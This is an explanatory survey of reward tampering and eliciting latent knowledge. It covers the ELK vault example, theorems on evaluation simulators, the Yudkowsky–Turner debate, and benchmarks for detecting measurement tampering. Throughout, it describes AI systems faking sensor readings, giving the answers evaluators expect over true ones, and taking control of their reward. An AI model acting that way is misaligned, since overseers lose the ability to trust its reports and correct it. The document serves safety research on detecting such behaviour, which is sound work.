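If the designers compute the cleaning robot's reward from the sensor reading, the robot learns the proxy in every room with a loose sensor. Remedies that depend on a correct reward in such rooms, like regret-based training, then train the robot to pursue the proxy. In the three-state room without a grille, turning the sensor is worth 1.00 and vacuuming 0.98, so a robot that vacuums has a regret of 0.02. On a deep carpet, where vacuuming succeeds half the time, vacuuming is worth 0.91 and the regret rises to 0.09. Regret-based training would replay those rooms until the robot turned the sensor in them. The guarantee of Abdel Sadek and colleagues still holds, but it now ensures only that the robot is good at getting "clean" readings.

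Designers can add more sensors, but a capable system might defeat those too. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines *measurement tampering* as manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. Its example is a programming system that forces its tests to pass without completing the task.

### The vault and the camera

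Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that runs a vault with a diamond in it. A *predictor* takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake while the video looks the same.

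To predict the video correctly, the predictor must have represented the replacement somewhere in its computation. If it could report whether the diamond was still there, people could reject the plan without understanding how the plan worked. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report facts like this one, which it represents internally but people cannot see.

The obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions. People train it on scenes they fully understand, for instance ones where a weak AI runs the vault, and hope that it also answers correctly in other scenes. At least two reporters do well on that training data:

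- The *direct translator* finds the relevant fact in the predictor's computation and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator looks for the diamond and checks whether its position is inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and the actions. It works out what a person would conclude from them and gives that answer.

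| Scene | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing happens | yes | yes | yes |
| a clumsy theft in full view | no | no | no |
| a theft that the labeller overlooks | no | yes | yes |
| a theft behind a perfect fake, after training | no | yes | none |

If the training data contain only scenes like the first two rows, both reporters have the same loss. A scene like the one in the third row favours the simulator. More careful labelling can therefore remove this advantage, but it doesn't give the translator one.

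### Attempts to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues test ideas through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a plausible case where it would produce the wrong reporter. One such case is enough to defeat a method, so a defeated method might still work most of the time. They chose this strict standard because they want methods that still work for systems much more capable than people.

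Some of the builder's proposals produce better labels. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the scene. If the camera's software has 100 weaknesses, the operator might exploit one that an observer doesn't think of. A reporter that simulates the observer then gets the answer wrong. A reporter that simulates someone who checks all 100 weaknesses gets it right, but it still fails when the AI uses a weakness that depends on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a network to predict well may be a much more efficient way to acquire such knowledge than any process that also explains it to people.

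Other proposals add a penalty that the simulator should find harder to avoid:

- *Complexity.* A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only definitions of a few human concepts. If the predictor describes the world in a very unfamiliar way, however, the definitions can become longer than the model of human reasoning.
- *Computation time.* The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reason from the video. This helps only if the training questions require hard enough reasoning, and a very large predictor makes translation slow too.
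- *Late dependence.* The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the final video, so a penalty could push the reporter to read earlier stages. But suppose a robber first disables the camera and then decides whether to steal the diamond. The predictor may establish that people will believe the diamond is safe before it establishes whether the diamond is safe.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another idea, which is to reward reporters that give different answers for two scenes with identical videos, one with the diamond and one without. A human simulator can't earn this reward because it must give the same answer for both scenes. But a reporter could also earn it by responding to some other hidden difference between the scenes, such as whether the robber is still in the building.

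Christiano and colleagues conclude only that every method they had found had a counterexample. They were optimistic about finding a method without one and considered approaches based on computation time especially worth pursuing.

### Two theorems about fallible evaluators

Friedl and colleagues formalize the problem. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own beliefs. If a football referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, his call is honest but not truthful when they mislead him. Honesty and truthfulness coincide when the agent is capable enough and has enough information to settle the question.

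An evaluator compares the agent's answer with the evaluator's own best guess and gives a reward of 1 if they match. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that gives the answer its evaluator would mark as correct instead of the one it believes. Christiano and colleagues' human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is a person.

In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, an agent judges whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer grades its judgements. Suppose some of the code contains a bug that appears only when two users save a file at the same moment, and the agent always recognizes it. What the agent should answer to maximize its reward depends on how often the engineer misses this bug:

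| Engineer misses the bug | Average reward for "incorrect" | Average reward for "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| always | 0 | 1 |

With a miss rate of 10% or 40%, the agent still earns the most reward by answering honestly. Above 50%, it earns more by calling the faulty code correct. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake *learnable* if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth.

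By their Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. The proof is that the reward is highest when the agent's answer matches the evaluator's, so an optimal agent gives the evaluator's answer even when that answer is wrong. A sufficiently capable agent knows the truth in such cases, so its answer is dishonest.

"Robustly capable" means exactly optimal, and real training stops before reaching that point. If 1% of the code has the bug and the engineer always misses it, an honest agent earns 0.99 on average instead of 1. Training that accepts any agent within 0.02 of the best average could still produce the honest one. Longer training and more data reduce this margin. In the clean-room example with an inspector who was predictably wrong 1% of the time, predicting the inspector became the shorter description after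 about 12,400 rooms. The theorem also assumes that the agent's answer affects only its reward, so it covers a system that answers questions about a sensor but not a robot that turns the sensor.

The engineer could remove from the training set all code that several users can run at once, leaving only programs that she judges correctly. But by Theorem 5.2, if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may still produce an evaluation simulator. This follows from Lemma 1, because rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the engineer have the same optimal policies on the remaining code. When someone later submits a program with the bug, an honest agent answers "incorrect" and the simulator answers "correct".

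Leaving out the doubtful cases is worthwhile because honesty is never optimal when they are included. Even without them, honesty is only one of several optimal policies, so something else has to select it.

The theorems leave two ways to do that. A training method may have an inductive bias towards honest agents, and so not be indifferent. Or the designers may use information from inside the network, since the impossibility result covers only strategies that depend on behaviour. If they could read the agent's beliefs from its internal activity, they could reward answers that match those beliefs. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its designers divide the world into the same variables, so they set aside the possibility that nothing inside the network corresponds to "the diamond".

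### Can a reward from sensors aim at the world?

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a broader claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on why he expects advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that nobody knows how to use rewards and sensory inputs to make a system pursue particular things in its environment. The argument has roughly four premises:

1. Training changes a system only through numbers that someone computes from observables, such as sensor readings or human ratings.
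2. For every such computation, some situations score well although the intended fact is false. No known function of a webcam's images is high only when everything outside the webcam is fine.
3. No known method makes the system pursue the fact behind the observables and not some function of the observables.
4. A sufficiently capable system that pursues such a function will find the situations described in premise 2 and bring them about.

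Premise 1 is consistent with Friedl and colleagues' point that a training objective cannot depend on what its designers cannot observe. It takes little account of what the system has already learned, which can strongly affect the goal it ends up with. Premise 2 is hard to dispute for any sensor that a system can reach. Most of the disagreement concerns premise 3. Yudkowsky thinks that current methods would produce a goal about the world only by accident, though he does not claim that such goals are impossible, since people have some.

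*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) gives reasons to expect the fourth premise to hold for agents that plan under uncertainty about what causes their reward. In the paper's example, a box displays a number showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can suppose that its reward is either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. To find out which, it can put a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward goes up, and the agent learns that its reward is the number the camera sees.

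The conclusion assumes that the agent thinks of both hypotheses, is not strongly biased against the one about the camera, and finds that the test requires little sacrifice and is worth it. It also assumes that the agent has some way to take control of its reward and can outwit people who try to stop it.

Even a slight suspicion that the reward depends on the sensor reading can give the cleaning robot reason to turn the sensor. If the reward depends on the floor, turning the sensor once loses that episode's reward of 0.98. If it depends on the reading, the robot gains an extra 0.02 in every later room, or 200 over 10,000 rooms. A robot that weighs all these rooms equally should try turning the sensor if it thinks the probability that the reward depends on the reading is above about 0.5%.

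Alex Turner replies in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that this describes an agent that already wants reward. In most deep reinforcement learning, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen or weaken the computation that led to an action. A network rewarded for cleaning floors may come to value clean floors, or vacuuming, without ever representing the reward.

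The simplest policy-gradient method makes this concrete. Suppose the robot turns the sensor with probability p and otherwise vacuums. The expected update to the log-odds of turning is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (reward for turning − reward for vacuuming)

At p = 0.5, the factor in front is 0.25. At p = 0.000001, it is about 0.000001, or 250,000 times smaller. If the robot never turns a sensor, the higher reward for doing so does not affect its weights. A robot that had learned to want clean floors might even avoid loose sensors if it understood that being rewarded for turning one would change what it wants.

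Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, which learned to run past the coins, support part of this reply because reward shaped their behaviour without becoming their goal. But this should give designers little reassurance, since the agents had not learned the intended goal either. Yudkowsky makes a similar observation about evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who want many other things.

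The two sides agree that a system need not pursue the quantity that trained it. They disagree about whether training can direct a system towards a fact about the world, and about what happens when a capable system keeps training where tampering increases its reward. Turner's argument is strongest when tampering is rare and the system stops learning before discovering it. It weakens if the algorithm seeks out untried actions or replays rooms with high regret, since both raise p. Tien and colleagues' robot arm, trained on a wrong reward, did find the states where that reward was too high. Its behaviour doesn't show whether it represented the reward or had only learned which movements were rewarded. Cohen and colleagues argue from assumptions rather than from an experiment, and the other side's small agents do not plan in the way those assumptions require.

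### Detecting measurement tampering

If the model that predicts the measurements also computes the truth behind them, designers may be able to extract it. Roger and colleagues built four text datasets to test this. In each, a model learns to predict several measurements of a fact, and the task is to turn that model into a detector of the fact itself.

| Dataset | Latent fact | Measurements | Training examples |
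|---|---|---|---|
| diamond in a vault | a short program leaves the "diamond" object in a list | three checks of the list's shine, hardness and printed contents | 25,000 |
| generated stories | an AI in a story reaches its profit target | what an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and its transactions | 3,825 |
| text properties | a text meets a given condition | whether an edited version contains positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film | 5,313 |
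| function correctness | a program does what its description asks | whether it passes each of its tests | 113,560 |

Each dataset has a *trusted* part, where the measurements always match the fact, and an *untrusted* part, where they may not. The designers see the measurements in both parts but never the fact in the untrusted part. In the diamond dataset, all three checks are positive in half of the 20,000 untrusted examples. The diamond is present in 8,000 of these and gone in 2,000, so the positive checks are wrong in one case out of five. A typical fake case removes the diamond, adds a rock of the same hardness, and rewrites the functions that report the shine and the contents.

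The experimenters score a detector by its AUC for ranking real cases above fake ones, where guessing gives 0.5. Roger and colleagues compared two simple baselines, which train the whole network on the trusted part alone or on all the measurements, with methods that include the following:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering.* In some untrusted examples, the measurements contradict one another, which suggests a failed attempt at tampering. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity, learns to distinguish these from trusted examples. The hope is that it also recognizes successful tampering.
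- *Dirtiness probing.* A probe learns to distinguish trusted positive examples from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake cases look stranger than real ones.
- *Probing after concept erasure.* The experimenters remove the direction in the network's activity that indicates whether all the measurements are positive. They then train a probe on the trusted part, so that it has to find another way to predict the label.
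- *Exclusion fine-tuning.* The network learns to predict each measurement everywhere, but when it learns to predict whether all of them are positive, the experimenters leave out untrusted examples with a negative measurement. This is meant to keep it from using signs of tampering to predict that combined result.

All four beat the baselines on the diamond dataset, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true labels. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning failed. Some simple methods scored well below 0.5 there, so they tended to score the fake cases higher than the real ones. Probing for evidence of tampering also helped on text properties. On function correctness, the dataset closest to everyday practice, no method clearly improved on the baselines, though the model was also poor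 at predicting the test results.

The post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, by the same team, explains why tampering might be easier to detect than other latent facts. A failed tampering attempt often leaves contradictory measurements, such as one hacked camera and one that still works, whereas a failed attempt to guard the diamond leaves measurements that consistently show it is gone. The text-property and function datasets contain no such strong evidence, which may be why the methods did worse there. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* relates the task to the wider problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, and likewise argues that tampering detection is more likely to work. A reviewer of the benchmark post objects that for most important tasks, people cannot build the robust, redundant measurements the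 approach needs.

In these experiments, nobody was trying to evade the detector. Once designers use a detector to compute a reward, it becomes another observable, and a policy may learn to satisfy the detector without producing the intended result. Roger and colleagues leave testing detectors against such a policy to later work.

### Reading the truth from a model that answers falsely

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately created models whose answers differ from their knowledge. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, for 96 models in total. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For sums, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit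 is one too high, so he rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78.

The experimenters then trained linear probes on the models' activity while the models answered easy questions as Alice, and tested the probes on hard questions answered as Bob. Alice is always correct, so the training labels fit both "the correct answer" and "what the model is about to say". A probe that learned the second would repeat Bob's mistakes. The experiment is a small-scale version of the choice between translator and simulator.

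Mallen and colleagues measured success by AUC too, here for ranking true statements above false ones. They report the share of the possible improvement that a probe achieves:

(AUC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor of 0.53 comes from probes trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling of 0.87 comes from probes trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best probe reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

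| Method | Share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| logistic regression on pairs | 75% |
| difference in means on pairs | 72% |
| difference in means | 69% |
| logistic regression | 68% |
| linear discriminant analysis | 60% |
| two largely unsupervised methods, fitted to Alice's easy questions | 54% each |
| the same two methods, fitted to all questions | 15% and 36% |

"On pairs" means the probe compares the model's activity after the question followed by a "true" answer with its activity after the question followed by a "false" one. The difference-in-means methods use the direction from the average activity for false statements to the average for true ones. On questions no harder than those in training, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

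The results depended heavily on which layer the probe read. Probes in middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's eventual output instead. The experimenters chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best probe on Alice's easy questions, which requires no knowledge of Bob's answers. Using this rule amounts to choosing an inductive bias, much like Christiano and colleagues' proposal to favour reporters that read early stages of the computation.

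They also tried just detecting that something was wrong. They recorded the probe outputs from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new example lay from that pattern. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of 0.95. Detection was almost perfect for most datasets where the model had learned to answer differently as Bob, and weaker where it hadn't, so the detector seems to respond mainly to the false answers rather than the name.

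These models make the task easier than it might be in practice. Each had to answer correctly as Alice, so training encouraged it to keep working out the truth. An evaluation simulator trained only on an evaluator's verdicts might not work out the truth in a form that a linear probe can read. Some methods were also sensitive to wording. When the experimenters varied the style of the questions given to one 7-billion-parameter model, the share recovered by one unsupervised method fell from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised probe fell only from 87% to 83%.

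### Newer methods

ACE, the algorithm that found two candidate rewards in CoinRun, has since been applied to tampering. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) trains several classifiers that agree on the labelled data and finds the unlabelled examples on which they already disagree most. It then trains them to disagree more confidently on those examples only. For instance, with 1,000 unlabelled examples and an assumed disagreement rate of at least 10%, it would train two classifiers to disagree more confidently on the top 100.

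This suits tampering better than methods that expect the truth and the proxy to be independent or opposed, because tampering may be uncommon. Averaged over six image and text datasets, ACE with an assumed minimum of 10% did better than all the other methods when the true rate was 10%. With an assumed minimum of 50%, it did badly when the true rate was lower. Daniels and colleagues report that ACE performed competitively with existing detectors on Roger and colleagues' benchmark, although it did not use the measurements from the untrusted part.

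Designers would usually choose between the classifiers by labeling a few new examples correctly, but they cannot do that if the fact stays latent. They can still compare each classifier with the recorded measurements and discard one that only predicts those measurements. In the clean room, that would eliminate the classifier that tracks the sensor, but the remaining one might track the brightness of the carpet instead of the dirt.

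Other recent work produces explanations in words. LatentQA (2024) and Activation Oracles (2025) train a separate decoder to answer questions about a model's internal activity. Split Personality Training (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model, with direct access to its internal state. This design draws on evidence that a model explains its own computations better than other models do.

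Both kinds of system are reporters in Christiano and colleagues' sense. They learn from questions that somebody could answer, so they too could learn to give the answer that person would expect. Better access to the internal state makes an honest answer easier to produce, which may shift the inductive bias towards it, but the training answers alone do not require the reporter to use that access.
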